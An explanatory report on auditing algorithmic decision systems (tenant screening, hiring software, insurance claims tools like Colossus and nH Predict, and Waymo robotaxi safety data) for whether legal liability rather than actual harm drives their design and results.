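- A landlord who uses either of the other two models must certify that the applicant has no voucher. Otherwise, SafeRent leaves out the score.
- SafeRent can give landlords a new tenant score for voucher holders only if an outside organization has validated it for them.

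The plaintiffs represented only applicants in Massachusetts, but eWeek reports that the change for voucher holders applies nationwide.

These changes closely follow the plaintiffs' claims. SafeRent does not have to count vouchers in its formula or change how it scores anyone else, so a Black applicant with the same credit history but no voucher can still get the same low score. SafeRent may also give landlords an ordinary credit score for a voucher holder if it names the company that supplied the score. An auditor should check whether landlords now accept more voucher holders or use the credit score to reject them instead.

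### Workday has not had to change its software

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's hiring software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025, the court issued a preliminary ruling that let applicants pursue the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June that the judge had refused to dismiss claims against the company.

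Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday, in its latest response on November 10, asked the judge to break up the age group and reject class actions that could cover millions of applicants. Mills gives March 9, 2027, as the hearing date. There is no ruling yet on whether the software discriminates, and no publicly known change to it because of the case.

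Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If this argument defeats a class action, vendors will have a legal reason to leave more settings to customers, even when the vendor is better able to find and correct bias. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. An auditor should check how long a vendor keeps records of which applicants its software scored, because rejected applicants may be unable to prove their claims without those records.

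### Do the checks continue when enforcement weakens?

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission did so in August 2026, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* says the agency argued that such cases exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to make decisions based on race.

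The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also rolled back a fair-lending rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, has sent a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidance on disparate impact to the White House for review. The guidance appears to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

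If firms stop checking their models after the retreat lowers their legal risk, liability was probably the reason they started. So far, there is little public evidence on whether they have stopped.

Even if they continue, private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal employment and housing law, and state laws still apply. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

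Suppose a vendor expects to lose $1 million a year to federal agencies and $4 million to private plaintiffs, and that checking its models would cut both losses in half. If the agencies stop suing, checking saves $2 million a year instead of $2.5 million. A vendor that cares only about money will keep checking its models as long as the checks cost less than $2 million a year.

A firm might also drop its checks because a different legal risk has grown. If it changes a model to help one group, members of another group may claim disparate treatment, and federal agencies now seem more sympathetic to that argument. The firm would still be responding to liability, but to a new risk rather than the loss of an old one. Pressure from customers or politicians could also lead a firm to drop its checks.

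To separate these explanations, an auditor should ask for testing records from before April 2025 to the present that show which groups the firm tested, what ratio it required and how many alternatives it tried. The most useful comparison is between similar products in places with different legal risks. If a firm keeps testing a model only where state law still creates a risk, legal cost is the most likely reason.

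Independent data for checking a vendor's figures may become harder to find. The EEOC has voted to propose ending the workforce demographic reports that employers file, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. An auditor who plans to use these reports should collect them soon.

### Look for results just above the legal line

A vendor that aims at the four-fifths guideline will tend to produce many models with ratios slightly above 0.8. An auditor can look for this by tallying the ratios of all the vendor's released models, as in this invented example.

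| Ratio | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 0.70–0.74 | 9 |
| 0.75–0.79 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.84 | 41 |
| 0.85–0.89 | 14 |
| 0.90–0.94 | 12 |

Without a target, the counts should change gradually from one row to the next. Here, they jump from 3 to 41 at the legal threshold of 0.8 and then fall again. If a vendor only hid its failures, there would be few models below 0.8 but no extra models just above it.

The auditor should use the data on which the vendor tested its models before release, because chance can hide the pattern in later results. If a model's true selection rates are 40% and 50%, and 100 people from each group apply, the measured ratio could easily fall between about 0.6 and 1.1. With 10,000 applicants in each group, it would usually fall between 0.78 and 0.83. A cautious vendor may aim for 0.85 or 0.9 to allow for chance variation, so the auditor should also look for a jump at those values.

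Age is a useful comparison because the guideline doesn't cover it. If the ratios for race and sex cluster just above 0.8, while the ratios for older applicants to the same jobs are spread widely on both sides of 0.8, the vendor was probably aiming at the guideline. The auditor should first check that the vendor knew the applicants' ages, since it couldn't have tested for an age disparity without them.

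## Check claims software for the likelihood of a dispute

When an insurer wrongly refuses a valid claim, it keeps money it owes the claimant. The claimant can dispute the decision, but most people don't. An insurer could therefore save money with software that predicts who will dispute a refusal, even if the software didn't judge claims any more accurately.

### What a wrongful denial saves

An insurer that denies a valid claim has to pay only if the claimant appeals and wins. If it then owes just the original benefit, its average saving is

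saving = *V* × (1 − *a* × *r*) − handling costs

where *V* is the value of the claim, *a* is the probability of an appeal, and *r* is the probability that an appeal reverses the denial. The table applies this to a $10,000 claim, before handling costs. The second and third rows use real rates from Medicare, explained below.

| Chance of appeal | Chance of reversal | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | $9,982 |
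| 11.5% | 80.7% | $9,072 |
| 18% | 95% | $8,290 |
| 40% | 90% | $6,400 |
| 100% | 90% | $1,000 |

Even if every claimant appealed, the insurer would gain $1,000 on average. Only handling costs or a further penalty can make a wrongful denial lose money.

The cost of processing appeals matters most for small claims. Suppose a claim is worth $200, an appeal costs the insurer $500 to process, and 90% of appeals succeed. Compared with paying the claim, denying it loses the insurer $72 on average if 40% of claimants appeal, but saves about $199 if only 0.2% do. An insurer that considered only its costs would pay the first group and refuse the second, although their claims were equally valid.

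An auditor should also check who keeps the saving. In many large employer health plans, the employer pays the claims and the insurer only processes them for a fee. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare benefits to older Americans for a fixed payment per member, so an insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care.

### How often people appeal and win

The best data come from Medicare Advantage, where insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, found that patients and providers appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

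The federal health department's inspector general reports in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) that 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where many patients recover after a hospital stay, in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

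Reversal rates differ by type of care. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* summarizes a companion report in which the same insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. An auditor should therefore use the rate for the type of care under review.

A high reversal rate does not show how many denials were wrong. Out of 1,000 nursing-facility denials, patients would appeal about 180 and win 171, and nobody would review the other 820. The share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if all 820 were correct, to 99%, if all 820 were mistakes.

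Even a reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong on the information the insurer had, because a doctor may send missing records with the appeal. An insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid an outside review. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* points out that an unresolved appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and that a loss at that stage lowers the plan's star rating, Medicare's measure of quality. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to reverse those it gets.

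### Why the harm may not affect the payment

As with injuries, a low rate of disputes reduces what a firm expects to pay. In health insurance, the law can also keep the payment small when a patient sues and wins.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law, governs most health plans that private employers provide. A patient who wins an ERISA lawsuit over a denial generally recovers the benefit the plan should have paid, and sometimes legal fees. The patient usually can't recover punitive damages or damages for becoming sicker. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot avoid this limit by suing under state law.

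Suppose a plan wrongly refuses a $10,000 treatment, and the patient's illness gets worse and causes a total loss of $500,000. If every patient in this position sued and won, the plan would still pay only $10,000 each, excluding legal fees, for a liability ratio of 0.02. If 0.2% disputed the denial and 90% of those won, the expected payment would be $18 per patient and the ratio would be less than 0.0001. Both payments would stay the same if the loss were ten times as large.

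### Colossus and the price of an injury

Car insurers have used software to value injury claims since the 1990s. The best-known program is Colossus, which Allstate introduced in 1995 and 1996. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) includes Allstate's full agreement with state regulators, which describes how the program worked.

1. An adjuster entered details of the injury, its treatment and the patient's prognosis.
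2. The program used about 10,000 rules to assign severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands.
3. A curve converted the points into a range of dollars for noneconomic damages, such as pain and suffering.
4. The program added the medical bills and lost wages that the adjuster had entered, and reduced the total by the adjuster's estimate of the claimant's share of the blame.

A senior employee then worked with the adjuster to set a range for negotiation. Allstate settled more than 90% of Colossus claims within that range.

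The likelihood of a dispute could affect the curve. Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate "tuned" the curve to recent settlements in each of 119 regions. It usually created separate regions within a state when settlements for similar claims differed by more than 10%. A settlement depends on both the injury and whether the claimant could credibly threaten to sue. If people in one region rarely hire lawyers and accept $12,000 for an injury that settles for $20,000 elsewhere, tuning will base future offers there on the lower amount.

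Tuning can also create a feedback loop, in which the program's values influence the settlements used to tune it. Suppose adjusters always settle for 5% less than the program's value, and the insurer tunes the curve only to those settlements. After ten rounds, the program would value the same injury at 40% less, before inflation. The agreement includes no claim that this happened at Allstate.

The regulators also looked at how Allstate handled claims from people with lawyers. They did not list a lawyer's identity or record of going to trial among the program's inputs, or report that either changed an offer. Lawyers could still have affected offers through the settlements used to tune the program, or because adjusters considered them when negotiating.

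### What regulators found at Allstate

A New York official told PropertyCasualty360 that Colossus had been a "black box" to regulators (*Allstate's Use of Colossus Cleared*, 2010). To learn how it worked, examiners spent more than 8,500 hours on the case. They reviewed over a million pages, interviewed more than 40 current and former claims employees, and analyzed data on nearly two million claims.

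They found no institutional underpayment and no improper choice of claims for tuning, but concluded that managers should supervise tuning more closely. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus, to audit its use of the program, and not to reward adjusters for settling above or below the program's valuation. Claims Journal (2010) reported that 45 states would share the $10 million settlement. The agreement set the money aside mainly to train regulators to examine claims software, and gave claimants nothing. The settlement equaled about $5 for each claim in the data.

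This is good evidence against a companywide policy of underpaying, but the examiners chose not to review individual claim files, so they made no finding on whether any particular claimant was paid fairly. The Consumer Federation of America, which had criticized Colossus, says the software's maker promised insurers significant savings in claims costs. Such savings could come from catching exaggerated claims or from underpaying valid ones.

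An auditor of a similar program should ask which settlements the insurer uses to tune it and whether the tuning data includes jury verdicts. The auditor can then fit the points-to-dollars curve separately for claimants with and without lawyers. If the same number of points is worth much more for claimants with lawyers, and the medical files show equally serious injuries in both groups, the program's valuations depend partly on how likely a claimant is to dispute the offer.

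### *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The best-known lawsuit over health claims software concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. Its owner, naviHealth, manages care after hospital stays for several Medicare Advantage insurers and has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. The estates of deceased patients who had lost coverage sued in November 2023, and living patients later joined them. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company keeps denying care because it knows hardly anyone will appeal.

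UnitedHealth Group gave its account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), and its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) formally denies the allegations.

| Issue | What the plaintiffs allege | What UnitedHealth says |
|---|---|---|
| Who denies care | nH Predict overrides patients' own doctors | Only physicians employed by naviHealth deny care, and they don't rely on nH Predict |
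| Errors | The company knows the model has a 90% error rate | Denied |
| Appeals | The company relies on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing | Denied |

The court has not decided any of these questions, and both of the plaintiffs' figures need careful interpretation. BenefitsPRO (2023) explains that the 90% is the share of appealed denials that federal administrative law judges reverse. At a 0.2% appeal rate, 1,000 denials would produce two appeals, which would be almost no evidence about the other 998 decisions. Healthcare Dive attributes the 0.2% figure to a KFF analysis of denials in 2021. That figure is far below KFF's own appeal rates for Medicare Advantage, so it probably describes a different kind of insurance.

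The inspector general's figures are better evidence. naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. But these figures cover admissions, while nH Predict mainly estimates how long a stay will last. UnitedHealth says its physicians have never relied on nH Predict to refuse admission.

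Even if UnitedHealth's own account is accurate, nH Predict could influence denials through scheduling. The company says care coordinators, who can approve care but not deny it, use the model to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. An earlier review gives a physician an earlier chance to end coverage. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient whose stay naviHealth projected at 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. One case proves little, but an auditor could check thousands of stays to see whether coverage tends to end on the predicted day even when patients' medical records differ.

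### Where the case stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs could win without proving that nH Predict was inaccurate.

As of September 2026, the court had not certified a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for the plaintiffs to request certification, with the case ready for trial about a year later. On September 1, the court extended an earlier deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order from September 18, so the class and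 trial dates may have changed.

*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) says that one measure of damages is how much members overpaid for their insurance. If the court accepts that measure for a whole class, UnitedHealth could owe money to people who never appealed, so the low appeal rate would protect it much less.

### Cutting costs without predicting appeals

An insurer can save money by concentrating its denials on expensive treatment, even if it doesn't predict appeals. The Senate report contains strong evidence that CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, did this. In an October 2022 presentation, CVS estimated that 225,000 denials of inpatient care had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. Approving up to 174,000 requests automatically would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each.

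CVS also tested a model for automatic approvals at two settings. The setting designed to maximize savings gained about $3.6 million on Medicare Advantage requests. The setting designed to maximize approvals lost more than $400,000, mainly because it approved more requests that CVS staff thought they should deny. CVS counted the cost of mistaken approvals, but its calculation, as the report describes it, did not include the chance of an appeal. CVS did not use these models to decide admissions during the years the Senate studied.

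UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. An employee wrote in a January 2023 email that post-hospital care had a high level of appeals and reversals. An insurer that mainly wanted to avoid disputes would probably not increase denials there, so plain cost-cutting fits this evidence better. But under the formula, denying an expensive claim can save money even when appeals are common, so the email does not rule out that the insurer gave appeals some weight.

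### Evidence that firms have considered predicting appeals

The closest thing to direct evidence also comes from UnitedHealthcare. In December 2022, a group of employees discussed using machine learning to "identify cases which may result in an appeal" and act on them earlier. They said they wanted to make the correct decision early and avoid appeals and reversals. At a follow-up meeting in January, they asked whether machine learning could flag such cases and how the company's clinical review could change the outcome of the appeal.

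The Senate subcommittee's majority staff inferred that UnitedHealthcare may have wanted to correct only the wrongful denials that people were likely to appeal. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the emails also fit an honest attempt to find out why so many denials were overturned on appeal. The report does not show that UnitedHealthcare built the model. CVS listed predicting the volume of appeals as a top priority in March 2020 but never used its model. A company could also want such a forecast just to decide how many staff to hire.

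Under the formula, if a patient has a 90% chance of appealing and a 90% chance of winning the appeal, denying a valid $10,000 claim still saves the insurer $1,900 on average, before the costs of the appeal. Approving the claim would be cheaper only if an appeal cost the insurer more than about $2,100 in staff time, lower ratings and other consequences. An auditor should therefore ask what the insurer thinks an appeal costs. If the estimate is a few hundred dollars, a program that approved expensive claims because appeals were likely would probably have some other purpose.

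### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful comparisons hold the cost of the care and the patient's medical need constant.

| Situation | If the insurer only cuts costs | If it also predicts appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients need the same care, but one is much less likely to appeal | It denies both equally often | It denies the patient who is less likely to appeal more often |
| A hospital hires staff to appeal for its patients | Its denials at that hospital stay the same | Its denials fall at that hospital |

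Denials could also fall at the hospital because the insurer learned from its reversals. In that case, they should fall for similar patients at other hospitals too. If they fall only where the new staff work, and the hospital is not sending better records with its initial requests, the insurer is probably responding to the threat of appeals.

Nursing home residents would be a good group to study. The HHS OIG report found that insurers denied 40% of their requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of everyone else's. The difference may reflect the care residents already receive, so an auditor would need to compare residents with similar medical needs but different chances of appealing, such as those with and without a relative who handles their paperwork.

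Internal records can provide more direct evidence. An auditor should look for

- inputs such as a patient's, doctor's or hospital's past appeals, or whether the claimant has a lawyer;
- a decision threshold that changes with the predicted chance of an appeal;
- savings forecasts that compare groups by how often they appeal;
- instructions to approve flagged cases without any new medical information.

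A forecast that subtracts expected reversals from total savings is ordinary budgeting and proves little by itself.

The lawsuit may reveal some of these records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to produce documents about nH Predict's design goals, projected savings from buying naviHealth, performance measures for relevant staff, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company does not have to produce the model's source code, data or rules. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what managers wanted from the model without being able to check its inputs, so a regulator with the power to demand those inputs should do so.

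The chance of an appeal can also enter a model by accident. Suppose an insurer trains software on past decisions and treats every denial that nobody reversed as correct. The insurer has wrongly denied claims from 100 patients in each of two groups, and 90% of appeals succeed. If 40% of the first group appeal and 1% of the second group do, appeals will correct 36 of the mistakes in the first group's data and about one in the second's. The software will then learn to deny more valid claims from the second group, even though nobody gave it an appeal score.

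To check for this, an auditor can have independent doctors review a random sample of unappealed denials without telling them what the insurer decided. If the original labels caused the problem, retraining the model on the doctors' answers should reduce wrongful denials most among patients who rarely appeal.

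## Test whether lower liability has meant less harm

An insurer can receive fewer appeals without making fewer wrongful denials, and a self-driving fleet can face fewer claims without having fewer crashes if other drivers are blamed for more of them. To find out whether harm has fallen, an auditor should compare the change in claims with the change in all injuries involving the system, including those for which the firm owes nothing.

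### How claims can fall without injuries falling

Suppose that human drivers have 100 injury crashes per 10 million miles and cause half of them, and that only the party that causes a crash faces a claim. Three hypothetical fleets drive the same roads.

| | Crashes it causes | Crashes others cause | Total | Fall in claims | Fall in all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 50 | 50 | 100 | – | – |
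| Fleet A | 5 | 30 | 35 | 90% | 65% |
| Fleet B | 5 | 50 | 55 | 90% | 45% |
| Fleet C | 5 | 95 | 100 | 90% | 0% |

The operators of all three fleets could advertise the same fall in claims. Fleet B prevents only the crashes it would have caused itself, while Fleet A also avoids many that other people would have caused. Fleet C stops so abruptly that other cars keep running into it, and it has as many crashes as the human drivers did.

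The general relationship is

fall in all harm = *s* × fall in harm the firm pays for + (1 − *s*) × fall in other harm

where *s* is the share of the original harm that led to liability. For Fleet A, this gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40%, or 65%. For Fleet C, the other harm rose by 90%, which cancels the improvement.

Claims files record only the first kind of harm. The auditor therefore needs a separate count of injuries from sources such as police or hospital records, and must measure both claims and injuries per mile, per scan or per decision.

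### Waymo's insurance claims

The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re worked together on *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), which compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against insured human drivers. NBC Bay Area gives the counts for 25.3 million driverless miles in four cities up to July 2024.

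| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% fewer |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 92% fewer |

The 92% reduction is an imprecise estimate because it is based on only two injury claims. Even if the human benchmark is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 99%.

Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay for reasons other than responsibility. General Motors' settlement with a motorcyclist whom the police blamed for the crash may be an example. Claims can also understate harm. A robotaxi's cameras record its crashes, so another driver with a weak case may not file a claim. That makes payments more accurate but lowers the claim rate without preventing an injury.

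The human benchmark may be wrong too. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) criticized an earlier Waymo and Swiss Re study for estimating how far insured people drive each year and for combining San Francisco with Phoenix, where driving is very different. However, a moderate error in mileage would not change the conclusion. If people drove 20% farther than a study assumed, the expected claims would fall from 78 to 65, and Waymo's nine would still be 86% fewer.

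### Counting every crash

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted crashes regardless of fault. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. Crash counts were hard to compare because self-driving companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while people often don't tell the police about a minor crash. The researchers removed duplicate reports, leaving 977 incidents from July 2021 to the end of 2024. They then excluded incidents that weren't crashes, didn't happen on a public road or didn't involve the automated system.

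They read the remaining 736 accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, answering yes or maybe for 22%. They compared crash rates only for Waymo's driverless cars, because other companies published little or no mileage data. Waymo had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. The human benchmark came from police reports and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

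| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

Waymo's total therefore fell along with its claims. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes. They didn't make this judgment for human drivers, but a rough comparison is possible. Police-reported crashes involve an average of 1.8 vehicles, according to Waymo. If each crash has one driver who is the main contributor, human drivers are the main contributor to about 56% of the crashes they are in.

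| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly caused by Waymo or the driver | 0.20 | 2.26 | 91% lower |
| Mainly caused by someone else | 1.08 | 1.80 | 40% lower |

On this estimate, Waymo resembles Fleet A. It greatly reduced the crashes it might have to pay for and reduced other crashes by less.

The result varies by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had just two reportable crashes. The San Francisco comparison also covers different areas, because Waymo drove mainly within the city while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding places.

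The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it is the right one for testing whether replacing today's drivers would reduce harm. But it doesn't show whether Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive person, which a court might want to know.

### Empty cars

Some of the fall in injuries is due to empty cars rather than better driving. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars, so there were fewer people to hurt. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied cars.

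*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses public federal data on driverless cars from several companies to estimate how much empty cars lower the injury rate. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious crashes involving driverless cars, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. For occupied driverless cars alone, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Even the remaining gap may have other causes, because a car carrying a passenger may use different roads, at different times, than one driving to its next pickup.

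Fewer injuries are still a benefit, whatever the reason. But crash rates per mile overstate the benefit of a taxi that often drives empty. If a robotaxi drives an empty mile for every mile with a passenger, it drives twice as far as a private driver for the same trip. An injury crash rate that is 81% lower per mile is then only 62% lower per trip. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public.

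### Injuries by type of crash

Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and also counts crashes regardless of fault. These are the main types of crash that injured someone, with totals calculated from the published rates.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
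| No other vehicle or person involved | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| All types | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% fewer |

The pedestrian figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars do more than avoid blame. Suppose pedestrians cause 30% of the crashes that injure them. If Waymo's cars prevented none of those, the total could have fallen by at most 70%. A fall of 93% means that the cars must also be avoiding many people who step out carelessly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the fault rule described earlier, would not always require a planner to slow down enough to do that.

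Waymo's improvement over human drivers was smallest for rear-end crashes. These make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but 48% of Waymo's. In most of Waymo's rear-end crashes, another driver probably hit the Waymo car, so Waymo's insurer is unlikely to pay. Waymo therefore has little financial reason to prevent much of the harm that remains.

Waymo chose the method, which raises the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% overall instead of 82%, and about 23% for rear-end crashes instead of 48%. Waymo made no such adjustment for serious injuries, which were 95% lower, or for crashes in which an airbag inflated, which were 82% lower.

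The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, just as police data normally leave out vehicles that weren't hit. If a car braked suddenly and caused two others to collide behind it, neither side's figures would include the car that braked. An auditor who wants to measure all the harm should look for these crashes in Waymo's reports to NHTSA, which must include some crashes that a self-driving car may have contributed to without contact.

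### Who hits whom from behind

Jang studied blame more directly. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often, a ratio of 1. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio stayed between 0.077 and 0.150 across the several definitions of a reportable crash that Jang tried.

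A low ratio can mean that the cars rarely hit anyone, that other drivers hit them unusually often, or both. If all the crashes in the invented example were rear-end crashes, the ratio would be 0.17 for Fleet A, 0.10 for Fleet B and 0.05 for Fleet C. Fleet C would have the best ratio even though it prevented no harm. Jang does not use mileage, so the study can include every company but cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

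Abrupt braking is the most obvious way for a fleet to become more like Fleet C. NHTSA's data on this are mildly reassuring. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) reports the agency's review of crashes up to June 2025, in which the automated car was the one hit in 97% of rear-end crashes. Here is what the driverless cars were doing before the crashes.

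| Movement before another vehicle hit the car from behind | Share |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 78% |
| Moving at a lower, constant speed | 13% |
| Slowing down | 9% |

Many of the stopped cars were waiting at a red light or in traffic, where a human driver would have stopped too. But a car that brakes hard, stops, and gets hit a second later probably counts as stopped, so the 9% may leave out some crashes that abrupt braking caused.

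Jang compared driverless cars with human-driven ones in the same position. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the driverless cars were stationary, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. Jang concludes that the data don't show abrupt braking distorting the rear-end result. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a car hit while braking hard is still moving, and the share of stationary cars can't show how many of the others were braking.

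The rate per mile is more useful. If Waymo's cars had avoided blame by provoking others to hit them, they should have been hit from behind more often than cars driven by humans. Teoh and colleagues found that they were hit from behind 40% less often. There were only 13 such crashes, so the true rate could be from 65% lower to 3% higher, which makes a large increase unlikely. Waymo's low ratio comes mainly from how rarely its cars hit the vehicle ahead.

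Total crash rates also depend less on who describes the crash. The companies write the accounts in the federal data. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other, based only on the points of contact described in these accounts. In 26 crashes, separately recorded contact points showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the main result.

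Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of account when they judged who mainly caused each crash. Suppose the companies' wording led the researchers to miss half the crashes Waymo mainly caused, so the true number was 20 instead of 10. Waymo's rate for these crashes would then be 82% lower than the human rate instead of 91%, but its total rate would still be 68% lower.

An auditor should also avoid using towing as a measure of harm, because companies may tow an automated car after a minor bump damages a sensor. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

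### A fleet with little blame and an uncertain total

Cruise, a self-driving company owned by General Motors, drove in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. After its first million driverless miles, it announced that it had 65% fewer collisions than human drivers overall, and 94% fewer in which it was the primary contributor. The human benchmark came from a University of Michigan study of ride-hail drivers. Chen and Shladover, at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that study might have counted some human crashes twice, which would make Cruise look safer.

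They compared both fleets with Uber drivers in San Francisco, using reports to state regulators. Waymo's crash rate was lower than Uber's, but Cruise's was higher. They had too little data to say whether either fleet was safer than human drivers, and the Uber figures came from 2020, when the pandemic changed traffic. Even so, Cruise might have had a low share of the blame for its crashes while crashing at least as often as human drivers. A benchmark for total crashes therefore needs as much scrutiny as the company's own record.

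In 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her. Teoh and colleagues write that the Cruise car probably injured her further. An auditor who sorted crashes only by who caused the first collision would miss any injury the Cruise car added. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October, and NHTSA later announced a consent order with the company over its failure to report the crash fully. Where possible, the auditor should check a company's reports against police and hospital records.

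### California's freeway ban on Waymo

Liability normally depends on someone being hurt, but a regulator can act before that happens. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. Carlson and Lung (2026), in *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, report that the department called this driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". In one incident, three robotaxis entered a construction zone on a closed part of U.S. Route 101. According to Waymo, the incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

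*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that this was the second restriction of the year. Similar incidents led to the first, in May, when Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. It began gradually bringing them back in late July. The DMV said the cars kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's changes. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo has again stopped driverless freeway rides in all its cities. The restriction will last until Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

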